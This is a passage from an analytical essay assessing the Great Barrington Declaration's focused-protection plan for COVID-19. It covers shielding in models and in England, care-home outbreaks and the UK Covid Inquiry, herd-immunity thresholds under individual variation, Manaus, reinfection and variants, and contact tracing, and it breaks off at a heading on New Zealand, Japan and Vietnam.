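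Even with this strategy, the second peak among the vulnerable could exceed their first if their adherence fell below 74% or if R after lockdown rose above about 2. An unrestricted epidemic would have started with an R of 2.8. Routine testing of the shielders allowed the general population more freedom, but the shielders had to accept limits on their own lives. The vulnerable and the shielders, together two-fifths of the population, therefore lived under special rules. Van Bunnik and colleagues called their model too simple for specific predictions and offered it as a way to explore trade-offs.

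In a model first circulated in 2020, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues at MIT divided Americans into young, middle-aged and old and looked for the lockdowns that would best balance deaths against economic losses. Lockdowns that differed by age did much better than a uniform one, and most of the gain came from stricter measures for the old. This supports the Declaration's intuition that age should guide policy. But the model's best policy still placed lighter restrictions on the young, and it required a long, strict lockdown for the old, whereas the Declaration made shielding voluntary.

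A Japanese team, Akamatsu, Nagae and colleagues (2021), came closer to modelling the Declaration's plan in *Model-based analysis on social acceptability and feasibility of a focused protection strategy*. They assumed that everyone above a chosen age was perfectly isolated. The government would let the virus spread among everyone else, but adjust social activity to keep hospitals within capacity. Deaths also had to stay at a level society would accept, and enough people had to become immune for the old to come out of isolation safely.

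The last of these requirements is a problem because people in isolation do not become immune, so everyone else has to supply the immunity for the whole population. Isolating more people protects more of them at first but makes the isolation harder to end. If Japan isolated everyone aged 60 and over, 65% of its people would remain. An R0 of 3 requires 67% of the population to be immune, so the plan would fail even if everyone under 60 caught the virus. With an R0 of 2.5, 92% of the under-60s would have to catch it, but an epidemic with that R0 normally ends after infecting about 89%. Britain's population is younger, yet at an R0 of 3 about 88% of its under-60s would still have to be infected.

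Akamatsu and colleagues concluded that the strategy could work in Japan only if R0 was 2.0 or less and the disease's severity was a tenth of their starting estimates. At the reported severity and an R0 of 2.5, at least 130,000 younger people would have died even with the over-60s isolated. They hoped the severity estimates would fall once infections without symptoms were counted, but they did not. They had used a fatality rate of 0.17% for people under 60, and the later age-specific estimates in the British example work out at about 0.18%.

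Shielding can help a good deal in models where the authorities also limit infection among everyone else, but it does much worse as a replacement for those limits.

### What shielding achieved in England

Britain tried the supplementary kind. SAGE first discussed shielding on 13 March 2020, and the policy began within ten days, with no evidence yet that it would work. According to *Rationale for the shielding policy for clinically vulnerable people in the UK*, it ran for ten months over two periods and eventually covered more than four million people. Government, businesses and charities provided practical and financial help. *Evaluation of the shielding initiative in Wales (EVITE Immunity)* records that health authorities told people to isolate for 12 to 16 weeks, even from others in the same home.

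Many vulnerable people could not be kept apart from the infected. Smith and colleagues cite official surveys from between mid-May and mid-July 2020, in which only 58% to 63% of England's clinically extremely vulnerable people avoided contact completely. The others may still have avoided most contact, so these figures do not mean that 40% of contact continued. But 74% of the clinically extremely vulnerable lived with somebody else, and 15% lived with a child under 16.

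Sharing a home limits what shielding can achieve. Suppose a woman avoids everyone except her husband, who lives normally through an uncontrolled epidemic and so has a 94% chance of catching the virus. If he has a 25% chance of infecting her once he catches it, her risk is about 24%. This is equivalent to a leak of almost 10%. Her husband could shield too, but then the shielded group grows and fewer people are left to build up immunity.

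The best estimate of what the policy achieved came only in May 2026. In *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths during 2020*, Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026) combined the health records of 24 million patients in England with a regular survey of whom people had met. They fitted an epidemic model to hospital admissions and deaths among people who were and were not shielding, then reran the model with the shielding group making as many contacts as other people of the same age. Edmunds, who had opposed Gupta's approach on the call with Johnson, was a co-author.

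Shielding directly prevented an estimated 2,300 to 3,500 deaths among people on the shielding list up to 1 December 2020, a reduction of about 23%. It also cut their hospital admissions by an estimated 25%. Shielders also infected fewer other people, which brought the estimated total to between 3,700 and 5,500 deaths prevented.

The percentages are probably more reliable than the counts, because the model's central estimate of all deaths was about 27,000, while the total inferred from the records is about 41,000. The survey also relied on people to judge their own risk, and nearly 8% said it was high, about twice the share on the official list. Some of the "shielding" contacts in the data may therefore come from people who were not shielding, in which case the study understates the effect. The study also excludes care homes.

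The reduction of a quarter is not directly comparable with the 80% in Smith's imperfect scenario, because both groups in the study were living through the same lockdowns. Shielding removed a quarter of the exposure that remained. By Edmunds's estimate, lockdown had brought R down to 0.7, about a quarter of its unrestricted value, so the shielders were left with about a fifth of normal exposure. Smith's 80% therefore looks about right for what England achieved at its strictest, when the shielders' relatives and carers were also staying at home. Nobody has shown that the shielders' exposure would have been as low if those relatives and carers had been going out to work and to restaurants.

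We can learn little from simpler comparisons of people who did and did not shield, because the people on the shielding list were already much sicker. A Welsh study found that they had almost four times the odds of dying, although COVID-19 caused a smaller share of their deaths (15% compared with 21%). The review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* rated the study inconclusive.

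Zarif, Joy and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding advice and its association with mortality in the COVID-19 pandemic*, matched 77,360 people whose family doctors had advised them to shield with the same number who had similar diagnoses but no such advice. The death rate among those advised to shield was half that of the other group in the first three weeks and 54% higher in the next nine. The early difference came too soon for shielding to have caused it, since people who die of COVID-19 usually do so two or three weeks after infection. The two groups probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

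### Care homes

Care home residents were much more exposed than the public, even though care homes ought to have been the easiest places to protect. In the cohort study *COVID-19 infection and attributable mortality in UK care homes*, 121 of 179 homes had outbreaks between March and June 2020. Residents of the English homes had confirmed infections at about 13 times the rate in the surrounding community. In the terms used above, their leak was far more than 100%, because the virus spread from resident to resident once it was inside.

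The virus entered care homes mainly through staff. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks in English care homes* (Rosello, Barnard and colleagues, 2022) simulated a typical nursing home with 47 residents and 94 staff. The home tested staff weekly and isolated residents who tested positive, but staff went home each day to the wider community. The chance of an outbreak within 30 days was 10% at July 2020's level of community infection, 42% at late September's and 90% at early April's. Smaller residential homes, which provide no round-the-clock nursing, had lower risks, but these also rose with community infection.

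A care home that keeps its precautions the same can still face several times the danger when more people around it are infectious, mostly because of the number of staff. In a home with 94 staff, the chance that at least one is infectious is 9% if one adult in a thousand is infectious, and 61% if one in a hundred is.

The Declaration advised nursing homes to test staff often, limit staff rotation and employ people who had already had the virus. Rosello and colleagues found that testing staff every day with rapid tests prevented 39% of outbreaks compared with no testing. That is worthwhile, but at April's level of infection, more than half of nursing homes would probably still have had an outbreak within a month.

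Immunity did more to prevent outbreaks. When half of the staff and half of the residents were immune at the start, the chance of an outbreak at April's level fell from 90% to 47%, and large outbreaks became rare. The Declaration's idea of staffing homes with immune people was therefore good in principle. But Rosello and colleagues estimated that only 13% of staff had recovered from the virus by late September 2020, too few to fill the homes' rotas. Many more would have become immune during a large epidemic, but the homes needed immune staff before it began.

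The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026) rejected the claim by Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, that the government threw a "protective ring" around care homes. The Inquiry found no such protection before mid-April 2020, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, said, "Care homes received insufficient protection at the time they most needed it" (Dementia Community, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module 6)*). *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) reported that more than 43,000 people in care homes died with COVID-19 between March 2020 and July 2022.

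Yates (2026), a mathematician who co-wrote the Smith study, summarised the Inquiry's findings on Bluesky. English hospitals discharged around 25,000 people into care homes between 17 March and 15 April 2020, many without a test. The Inquiry accepted that hospitals needed the beds, but it criticised England, Wales and Northern Ireland for not initially advising homes to isolate everyone who arrived. Officials didn't know which homes had room to isolate people, although a pandemic exercise in 2016 had identified the need to plan for this.

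Official advice also told care workers to keep two metres away from the people they cared for, which is impossible while washing or dressing someone. Some workers improvised protective clothing from bin bags and festival ponchos. The Inquiry made eight recommendations, which included calls for plans to isolate residents and for financial support, ready in advance, for care workers who have to stay at home.

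The economist David Paton thinks the Inquiry concentrated on the wrong causes. In *The Covid Inquiry has a care home blindspot* (2026), he cited studies from England and Wales that attributed only a small proportion of care-home outbreaks to hospital discharges, and argued that staffing levels and the quality of care mattered more. He also pointed out that deaths without COVID-19 on the certificate peaked in the homes at the same time. He acknowledged that some of these were probably undiagnosed COVID-19, but others may have resulted from disrupted care.

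Paton is probably right about discharges, since blocking infection from hospitals made little difference in Rosello and colleagues' simulation. But this makes focused protection harder, because a government can easily order hospitals to stop sending untested patients into care homes, while it can't stop care workers from going home at night.

In the same simulation, banning visitors, the harshest measure the homes took, had only a small effect on outbreaks. The Inquiry found that the limits on visiting did enormous harm to residents and their families. Many residents declined without company, and some died without their relatives beside them. A government that tries to block every remaining route of infection may therefore cause great suffering for little protection.

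### "Never properly tried"

The Declaration's supporters reply that this record doesn't count against focused protection, because governments never properly tried it. They say officials focused on restricting people at little risk and neglected the people in danger. The Great Barrington Declaration's FAQ adds that working-class people had to keep going to work even if they were at high risk.

Britain's record in spring 2020 doesn't show the best that a determined government could do. Care homes went without basic protection for the first weeks, and many of the failures the Inquiry found were avoidable. The shielding programme was also narrow. *Comparison of COVID-19 outcomes among shielded and non-shielded populations* (Jani, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reported that in the west of Scotland it covered 2% of the population, while another 27% were at moderate risk but were not advised to shield.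 Britain also never combined shielding with normal life for everyone else, which was what the Declaration proposed.

The following winter is a better test because care homes had most of a year to learn. By January 2021 they had regular testing, more protective equipment and tight limits on visitors. Rosello and colleagues report that 2,386 residents in England and Wales died of COVID-19 in the third week of that month, 45% of all deaths from the disease. Weekly deaths fell to between 7 and 20 by June, after vaccination and with much less infection in the community. Better shielding had not been enough while infection outside the homes was high.

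A supporter could answer that even these homes had not gone far enough, and some evidence supports this. In spring 2020 the staff of 17 French nursing homes moved in with their residents for several weeks. Joël Belmin and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* that only one of the 17 had any cases among its residents, compared with nearly half of nursing homes nationally. The homes were volunteers and may have been better run than most. Still, a home that let almost no one in or out could keep out nearly all infection for about a month.

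Staff might not have kept this up for three to six months, and an uncontrolled epidemic would have made it harder to replace those who left. At the peak of Smith's simulated epidemic with perfect shielding, about 3.5% of the population caught the virus each day. A nursing home with 94 staff living in the community would have had about three new staff infections a day and lost roughly a fifth of its staff in a week. Replacements can also carry the virus between homes. Rosello and colleagues assumed that about 20% of replacement staff also worked in another home, compared with 1% of regular staff.

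The reply is correct that Britain never tried the complete strategy. But Britain did try shielding, at a time when lockdowns were reducing infection around the people being shielded. Letting the virus spread freely among everyone else, the part Britain left out, would have raised the number of infectious carers, spouses and grandchildren. The vulnerable would have been worse off unless the extra effort had cut the leak from about a fifth to a few per cent.

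Live-in staff could not have kept most high-risk people apart from the infected, because about nine in ten of them, both in Smith's model and on England's list, lived outside care homes. For those who shared a house with a worker or a schoolchild, equivalent protection would have required someone to move out until the epidemic ended. The Declaration proposed that they have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors.

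## Whether infection could build lasting herd immunity

Even successful shielding of vulnerable people had to end some day, and the Declaration relied on immunity among everyone else to make that safe. Its third premise was therefore that infection would protect people well enough, and for long enough, to keep the virus away from the vulnerable once shielding ended. The BMJ reported Kulldorff's argument that letting low-risk people stay active would bring herd immunity sooner and so shorten the lockdowns and the harm they did.

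### The threshold and the overshoot

The herd immunity threshold follows from the definition of R0. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, the same share of the infections each case would have caused never happens. Each case then infects R0 × (1 − p) others. The epidemic stops growing when that number falls to 1, which happens when

p = 1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 3, the threshold is 67%.

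Crossing the herd immunity threshold doesn't stop the epidemic. In the simplest model with an R0 of 3, the epidemic peaks at that moment, with about 30% of the population infected at once. Those people each infect slightly fewer than one other person on average, so infections fall only gradually, and by the end 94% of the population has caught the virus. Epidemiologists call the infections beyond the threshold overshoot. Here they amount to 27% of the population, which in Britain would have been about 18 million people. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies*, a paper by epidemic modellers, warned that officials would have to explain this very carefully to the public so that people did not drop their precautions too early.

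Overshoot also undermines the claim in the Great Barrington Declaration's FAQ that, according to basic theory, lockdowns "do not reduce the total number of cases in the long run". A lockdown that ends while nearly everyone is still susceptible only delays the epidemic. But measures that slow the epidemic as it nears the threshold can cut the total infected from 94% of the population towards 67%, even without a vaccine. The claim would be closer to the truth if immunity faded and everyone eventually caught the virus, but then herd immunity would not protect the vulnerable for long.

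In principle, a government could avoid most of the overshoot by having few people infected when the population reached the herd immunity threshold. Tobias Brett and Pejman Rohani, of the University of Georgia, tested this idea on a model of the United Kingdom in *Transmission dynamics reveal the impracticality of COVID-19 herd immunity strategies* (2020). Social distancing first had to bring transmission into a narrow range, because too much distancing stopped immunity from building up and too little overwhelmed the hospitals. Distancing then had to continue for a long time and loosen as immunity grew, though nobody could measure immunity in real time. Brett and Rohani concluded that no government could do this in practice.

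The Great Barrington Declaration did not propose to steer the epidemic. If low-risk people lived normally, as the plan intended, the epidemic would overshoot the herd immunity threshold. If they stayed cautious, it could stop short of the threshold, as it did when Smith and colleagues simulated halved contacts.

### A stable rate of infection

The *Great Barrington Declaration* defines herd immunity as the point at which the rate of new infections is stable, which fits two very different situations. The rate is briefly stable at the peak of a single epidemic, when more people are catching the virus than at any other time. It is also stable once a disease is endemic, meaning that it circulates permanently and each case infects one other person on average. The definition isn't mathematically wrong, since the immune share of the population is at the threshold in both situations, but most readers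 would take herd immunity to mean that the danger has passed. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives the more usual definition, that enough people are immune to keep R below 1 without anyone having to reduce their contacts.

The danger that remains once the virus is endemic depends on how long immunity lasts. If R0 is 3 and immunity to infection lasts two years on average, about two-thirds of the population is immune at any time, and about a third of the population catches the virus each year. In that case, someone who has never had the virus and lives normally has about a 63% chance of catching it within a year. If immunity lasts ten years instead, the chance is about 18%.

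An old person who has just come out of successful shielding is in this position. If immunity lasted two years, shielding would mostly have postponed their infection, which is what the FAQ said lockdowns did.

In her later witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Gupta wrote that immunity from natural exposure "does not durably block infection", though protection from severe disease can be lifelong, and that the virus had reached its expected endemic state. She also rejected as "entirely untrue" the Memorandum's suggestion that populations might never reach herd immunity because infection was unlikely to give long-lasting protection against reinfection. Yet her statement and the Memorandum agree on how durably infection blocks reinfection. They differ mainly over whether to call the result herd immunity, which matters less to a shielded person than the 63% figure.

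### Variation between people

The formula 1 − 1/R0 assumes that everyone is equally likely to catch the virus and pass it on. But a waiter who shares a flat with five friends will probably catch it long before a retired person who lives alone. An epidemic reaches the most exposed and most susceptible people first. Their immunity prevents more future infections than the average person's would, and the people left are harder to infect. Immunity from infection can therefore halt an epidemic sooner than the same amount of immunity spread at random.

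Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, worked out how much sooner. They measured variation by the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They assumed that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a common family of skewed curves that has nothing to do with the later Gamma variant. When a share S of the population has not yet caught the virus, R is then no longer R0 × S but

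R0 × S^(1 + CV²)

Setting this equal to 1 and solving for the share who have caught the virus gives the threshold:

1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + CV²))

With an R0 of 3 and a CV of 1, S² must equal one third, so S is 58% and the threshold is 42%. If people differ in their number of contacts instead of their susceptibility, the threshold is lower still, because the people most likely to catch the virus are also the most likely to spread it. CV² in the formula becomes 2CV², and the threshold is 31%.

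The table uses these formulas with an R0 of 3. The last column comes from a related equation in Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2 lowers the herd immunity threshold*.

| CV | Threshold if susceptibility varies | Threshold if contacts vary | Final share infected in an uncontrolled epidemic (susceptibility varies) |
|---|---|---|---|
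| 0 | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 52% | 86% |
| 1 | 42% | 31% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% | 33% |

Variation makes the whole epidemic smaller, but an uncontrolled epidemic still overshoots the herd immunity threshold. With a coefficient of variation of 1, the threshold is 42%, but the epidemic infects two-thirds of the population.

The argument was about the size of the CV; hardly anyone disputed the mathematics. In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) allowed for differences in age and social activity and got a threshold of about 40%, compared with 60% from the simple formula. They also warned that very strict measures would leave a population without herd immunity, so infections would return if governments eased them too quickly. *The risk for a new COVID-19 wave* (2020) used a CV of 0.48 for both social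 activity and susceptibility, and noted that Gabriela Gomes, a mathematical epidemiologist at the University of Strathclyde, and her colleagues had used values between 2 and 4.

With values that high, the herd immunity threshold becomes very low. Agência FAPESP, the news service of a Brazilian research funder, reported that the group's estimates for Belgium, England, Portugal and Spain tended to fall between 10% and 20%. *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves* showed that extreme variation (equivalent to a CV of about 3.2) would lower the threshold to 8% even with an R0 of 2.5, though this was a mathematical example, not a measurement of COVID-19. Low thresholds still entered the policy debate. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a paper critical of lockdowns, listed estimates of 43%, 10–25% and 10–20% as reasons to reject the usual 60%.

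### Why the lowest estimates were too low

Nobody can observe how much people vary in susceptibility, so Gomes's group inferred it from the course of the epidemic. If infections slowed sooner than predicted by a model that assumed equal susceptibility, the group took the difference as a sign of variation. But infections also slow when people avoid each other, and both causes produce much the same curve of daily deaths.

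Gomes and colleagues' 2022 paper shows that first-wave estimates of the herd immunity threshold depended heavily on a guess about behaviour. When they fitted their model to deaths in England and Scotland up to 1 July 2020 and assumed that people's contacts stayed at their lockdown level, the threshold was about 34% (range 25–57%). When they assumed that contacts were returning to normal over 120 days, the same deaths gave a threshold of about 15%. Using deaths up to February 2021, they estimated 25–29%, well above the 10–20% estimated in 2020. A model without variation between people gave 63–67%.

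The later estimate has some support. The models with variation fitted the deaths far better than the uniform one. Surveys of people's contacts gave an average CV of about 0.9, close to the 1.1 that Gomes and colleagues inferred from deaths. But their main fit assumed that contacts returned to normal along a straight line after the first lockdown, and a uniform model with a more flexible curve would have fitted better. When the team instead used an index of government restrictions to guide the curve, all the models fitted worse, and the advantage of including variation shrank to about a fifth.

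The contact surveys may also overstate how much people's contact rates differ over the long term. Only differences that persist for months will lower the threshold lastingly, but most surveys cover a single day, so someone who went to a wedding that day looks unusually sociable. In one survey that covered two days, averaging them reduced the CV by 17–28%. However, the surveys miss biological differences in susceptibility. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling of infectious diseases*, showed that such differences act as though a fixed share of people could not catch the virus, but called the phenomenon "almost impossible to measure or quantify".

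A CV between 0.5 and 1 seems easiest to defend, which would put the threshold for the original virus between 30% and 60%. Critics who treated 60–70% as settled were too confident, and this part of the case for the Declaration was scientifically stronger than they acknowledged. But in Gomes and colleagues' own model, an uncontrolled epidemic in England would still have killed about 225,000 people, compared with 460,000 if everyone were alike, and they called letting that happen "unimaginable".

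### What the Declaration's authors expected

In May 2020, Gupta told the online magazine UnHerd that the epidemic was on its way out. In her witness statement, she conceded that she may have worded the remark badly, but denied meaning that infections would never rise again. She fairly pointed out that she would hardly have spent September planning for a second wave if she had believed that.

Gupta's wider account of 2020 is harder to accept. She holds that by the spring enough people were immune to keep infections low over the summer, and that infections rose in the autumn because immunity had fallen back below the threshold. By Edmunds's figures, only about 7% of the British population had caught the virus by September. For 7% to be the threshold at an R0 of 3, susceptibility would need a CV of nearly 4, or contacts would need a CV of about 2.7, which is roughly three times what the contact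 surveys found. Gupta replies that antibodies fade within months, so surveys that test for them miss many past infections, and that earlier colds from related coronaviruses had given many people some protection. Either would help her case, but the surveys would have to have missed a very large number of infections.

She also argues that if the first lockdown had been holding infections down, they should have surged when it ended. But people had not gone back to their old habits. Immunity is only one way to get R below 1, so low infections in a cautious population do not show whether R would stay there if everyone behaved normally.

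The most important forecast was Kulldorff and Gupta's claim that their own plan, focused protection, would end the pandemic in three to six months. No country adopted the plan, so nobody tested the forecast directly. It was reasonable for a single wave, since an uncontrolled epidemic with an R0 of 3 burns out within several months. But if the plan had started in October 2020, the predicted end would have fallen between January and April 2021, when new variants were spreading on several continents.

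Bhattacharya made a more testable claim in January 2021, when he and Sanjiv Agarwal argued in the Indian news site ThePrint that most Indians already had natural immunity and that vaccinating the whole population could do great harm. A survey that month found antibodies in about 56% of Delhi residents. But three months later, the Delta variant filled the city's hospitals in one of the deadliest waves of the pandemic.

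New York City's second wave had already cast some doubt on a herd immunity threshold of 10–20%. About a fifth of the city's residents had caught the virus by the end of spring 2020, enough to pass that threshold, but infections rose again that winter even though people still had fewer contacts than before the pandemic. A high CV could explain why the second wave was smaller than the first, but not why it happened at all if the threshold was that low.

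### Manaus

Manaus, a city of about two million people in the Brazilian Amazon, came closer than almost any other large city to an uncontrolled epidemic. Its first wave peaked in the spring of 2020, and infections then stayed fairly low for months while people resumed much of normal life. Lewis Buss, Ester Sabino and colleagues tested stored samples from blood donors for *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon during a largely unmitigated epidemic* (published in *Science*). In June, 44% of donors had antibodies. The team corrected for infections that left no detectable antibodies and for antibodies that had faded, and estimated that 66% of the population had caught the virus by June and 76% by October.

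That was above the 67% threshold for an R0 of 3 but below the 89–94% expected from an uncontrolled epidemic in a uniform population. The difference could reflect either some caution or some variation between people. Until December, Manaus appeared to have reached herd immunity through infection, with a terrible loss of life.

Then a second wave came and killed more people than the first. Sabino and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that Manaus hospitals admitted 3,431 COVID-19 patients in the first 19 days of January 2021, up from 552 in the same days of December. Hospitals ran out of oxygen. The paper offered several explanations, which could all be partly true. The estimate of past infections might have been too high, immunity might have faded, and a new variant might have spread faster or escaped existing immunity.

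The 76% estimate comes from blood donors, who are healthy adults who choose to come in and may not resemble the rest of the city. It also depends on a correction for fading antibodies, since fewer donors tested positive in October than in June. Pritesh Lalwani and colleagues recruited a separate group of about 3,000 Manaus residents between August and October and found antibodies in only 29%. Their participants were also volunteers. The 29% is uncorrected, and many people's antibodies had already faded by then, so the two results are closer than they look.

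Deaths are another check on how many people in Manaus had caught the virus. Assuming 66% had, the city's fatality rate matched the one Levin and colleagues predicted from its residents' ages. If only half as many people had caught it, the rate would have been about twice the prediction. That is possible, because the city's hospitals were overwhelmed and many people died without treatment. The most likely figure for October is therefore somewhat below three-quarters, but probably above half.

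The variant, later named Gamma, appeared in Manaus around November. Nuno Faria and colleagues, also in *Science*, estimated that it was 1.7 to 2.4 times as transmissible as the earlier virus, and that an earlier infection gave 54% to 79% of the protection against Gamma that it gave against older strains. Even the mildest values from the two ranges are together enough to explain a large wave. Suppose that R0 had been 3, that 70% of residents had caught the virus, and that infection cut the risk of catching the same strain again by 84%. With those values and normal contacts, Gamma would have had an R of about 2.7 in a uniform population, or 2.0 with a CV of 1.

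Reinfections made up part of the second wave. Carlos Prete and colleagues followed repeat blood donors in Manaus and found that between 14% and 39% of their presumed Gamma infections were reinfections, depending on how strictly reinfection was defined.

Zenone, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing natural herd immunity media discourse in the United Kingdom and the United States*, cited Manaus as a place where herd immunity had not developed although most people had been infected. That is probably too simple, because the city may well have had herd immunity against the original virus for a few months. A defender of the Declaration can fairly add that Manaus never had focused protection, so its deaths are little evidence of how well shielding works. But Manaus had an epidemic as large as the Declaration's plan required, and the resulting immunity lasted less than a year.

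### Reinfection and new variants

The first large measurement of immunity after infection came from SIREN, a study of hospital staff in England. Victoria Hall and colleagues regularly tested more than 25,000 of them and reported in *The Lancet* in April 2021 that those who had already had the virus were 84% less likely to catch it during the following seven months. This result helped the Declaration's case. The protection was as strong as many scientists had expected in October, or stronger, and most of the reinfected staff had mild symptoms or none.

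Imperfect protection still raises the threshold. Let σ be the risk of catching the virus after an earlier infection, relative to the risk before, so that SIREN's result corresponds to a σ of 0.16. If everyone has already had the virus, each case infects R0 × σ others. If that is above 1, the virus keeps spreading no matter how many people have had it, and there is no threshold to reach. Otherwise, Montalbán and colleagues' formula becomes

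1 − ((1/R0 − σ)/(1 − σ))^(1/(1 + CV²))

R0 changed too. Gomes and colleagues cite estimates that the Alpha variant was up to 30% more transmissible than the original virus and Delta about 80% more, which for Delta would raise R0 from 3 to 5.4. The table uses SIREN's figure for the original virus and Delta, and for Omicron it uses the 45% protection found in the later synthesis described below.

| Virus | R0 | Protection against reinfection | Threshold, no variation | Threshold, CV of 1 |
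|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, perfect immunity | 3 | 100% | 67% | 42% |
| Original | 3 | 84% | 79% | 55% |
| Delta | 5.4 | 84% | 97% | 83% |
| Omicron (BA.1) | above 5 | 45% | none | none |

An uncontrolled epidemic of the original virus would have infected 94% of a uniform population, or 67% with a CV of 1. Both figures are below Delta's herd immunity threshold, so a country that had completed the Declaration's plan by April 2021 would still have been vulnerable to Delta, though the wave would have grown slowly at first. Past infection gave only 45% protection against Omicron, which arrived that November. Protection that low can produce herd immunity only if R0 is below about 1.8, so no amount of past infection could have produced it at normal levels of contact.

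These figures are rough because they assume that reinfected people are as infectious as anyone else, which probably overstates the problem, and that protection stays constant, which understates it. In 2020, Montalbán and colleagues had listed the main ways a population can lose herd immunity: transmissibility can rise, immunity can fade, a new lineage can evade it, and a population above the threshold in summer can be below it in winter.

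The Omicron row draws on *Past SARS-CoV-2 infection protection against re-infection* (2023), the COVID-19 Forecasting Team's synthesis of 65 studies from 19 countries, published in *The Lancet*. The synthesis separates protection against reinfection from protection against severe disease.

| Protection from an earlier infection | Ancestral virus, Alpha and Delta | Omicron (BA.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Against reinfection, after 40 weeks | 79% | 36% |
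| Against severe disease, after 40 weeks | 90% | 89% |

The 45% used above is the average for Omicron across all the intervals in the studies. Protection against reinfection held up fairly well for most of a year before Omicron, but was weak and faded quickly afterwards. Protection against severe disease barely changed.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hiam Chemaitelly, Laith Abu-Raddad and colleagues reported the same change in national records from Qatar. Before Omicron, infection gave strong protection against reinfection, which declined little over time. In the Omicron period, protection was strong only for people infected recently, and it had mostly gone within a year. In both periods, an earlier infection protected well against severe disease.

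### Protection for the infected and for the shielded

The Memorandum correctly predicted recurrent epidemics, but for the first two years immunity waned slowly and the virus came back mainly because it evolved. A strategy that depended on lasting herd immunity failed either way, but a better-informed critic in 2020 would have given more weight to evolution and less to waning.

Alwan and colleagues also wrote that there was no evidence of lasting protective immunity after infection, which was close to literally true because the virus was so new. HuffPost UK's *Herd Immunity Is Back On The Agenda* described the evidence as of October 2020, including reports of reinfection and studies in which antibodies fell steeply within three months. It also mentioned T cells, white blood cells that recognise and destroy infected cells, as a possible second defence. The drop in antibodies turned out to be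 a poor guide to how dangerous a second infection would be. The Memorandum was too pessimistic about protection against severe disease, and Gupta was largely right about it.

That success helps the case for focused protection less than it seems to, because infection gives durable protection against severe disease only to people who catch the virus and survive. Shielding was meant to keep the vulnerable from catching it. Gupta herself said old people were in danger because they had never encountered this virus before, and people the plan successfully shielded would still not have encountered it at the end. An 80-year-old who came out of shielding after six months would have faced the same roughly 8% risk of dying from a first infection as before, with the virus still circulating and Delta and then Omicron soon to bring it back in waves.

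Infection did not build lasting herd immunity in the rest of the population. If it had, a shielded 80-year-old might have gone years without being exposed to the virus. Instead, shielded people needed immunity from another source before they stopped shielding, which in practice meant a vaccine.

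## Whether infections could be held down until vaccines arrived

The John Snow Memorandum predicted that vaccines would soon provide immunity, and called on governments to hold infections down until then. By October 2020 a few countries had done this, but nobody could yet be sure when a vaccine would arrive.

### How tracing is meant to replace closures

General restrictions keep everyone apart, although very few people are infectious on any given day. Testing, tracing and isolation aim to separate only those few from everyone else. Someone with symptoms takes a test. If it is positive, tracers ask whom that person has met, so that those contacts can stay at home before they become infectious. Tracers have very little time, because infected people usually become infectious within a few days, often before they feel ill.

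Multiplying four shares together gives a rough estimate of how much spread quarantining contacts prevents. The table compares two hypothetical systems in a population whose caution has already lowered R to 1.3.

| | Good system | Mediocre system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the system finds | 80% | 60% |
| Contacts it reaches | 90% | 70% |
| Contacts who stay at home | 90% | 60% |
| Infectious period still to come when they do | 80% | 60% |
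| Onward infection prevented | 52% | 15% |
| Resulting R | 0.6 | 1.1 |

None of the mediocre system's figures looks disastrous, but the epidemic grows under it and shrinks under the other.

The number of cases matters because laboratories and tracers can only do so much in a day. With 100 cases a day and ten contacts each, tracers have a thousand people to call. With 20,000 cases they have 200,000. Results then come back late, contacts hear after they have already infected someone, and the last share in the table falls. In a model that Mirjam Kretzschmar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2020, a testing delay of three days or more kept R above 1 even if everything else about the tracing was perfect. Slower tracing means more cases, which slow the tracing further. Sebastian Contreras, Viola Priesemann and colleagues found a tipping point of this kind in their own models.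 Below it, tracing and moderate caution kept infections stable, and above it they ran away. (Priesemann also signed the Memorandum.)

Even with unlimited staff, contact tracing would amount to a general restriction when cases are high. If there are 20,000 new cases a day and ten contacts of each stay home for 14 days, 2.8 million people are in quarantine at any time. That is about 4% of Britain, and most of them are not infected.

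Tracers also have to know roughly where the virus is. According to the BBC's coverage of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, containment had failed by 12 March 2020, but the experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading.

Britain had to build most of its test-and-trace system during the epidemic. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that none of the four nations had standing capacity to test and trace at scale. Public Health England had a budget of £287 million for 2019/20, and the government later allocated £37 billion to NHS Test and Trace. In September 2020 SAGE judged that the system was still having only a marginal effect on transmission, because few people engaged with it, tests were slow and many contacts probably did not isolate. In surveys that Louise Smith, James Rubin and colleagues reported in the *BMJ*, fewer than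 half of people with symptoms said they had isolated fully.

SAGE may have been too pessimistic about contact tracing. In late September a spreadsheet error left 15,841 English cases out of the tracing system for several days, and some areas lost many more cases than others. Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber treated the error as a natural experiment in a *PNAS* paper. They estimated that proper tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections than late tracing over the next six weeks. That is a surprisingly large effect for a system that worked so badly, and the estimate depends on the missed cases having been spread more or less at random across the country. But it is better evidence than most on this question, and it suggests that even bad tracing was worth having, although it did not stop the autumn wave.

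### New Zealand, Japan and Vietnam

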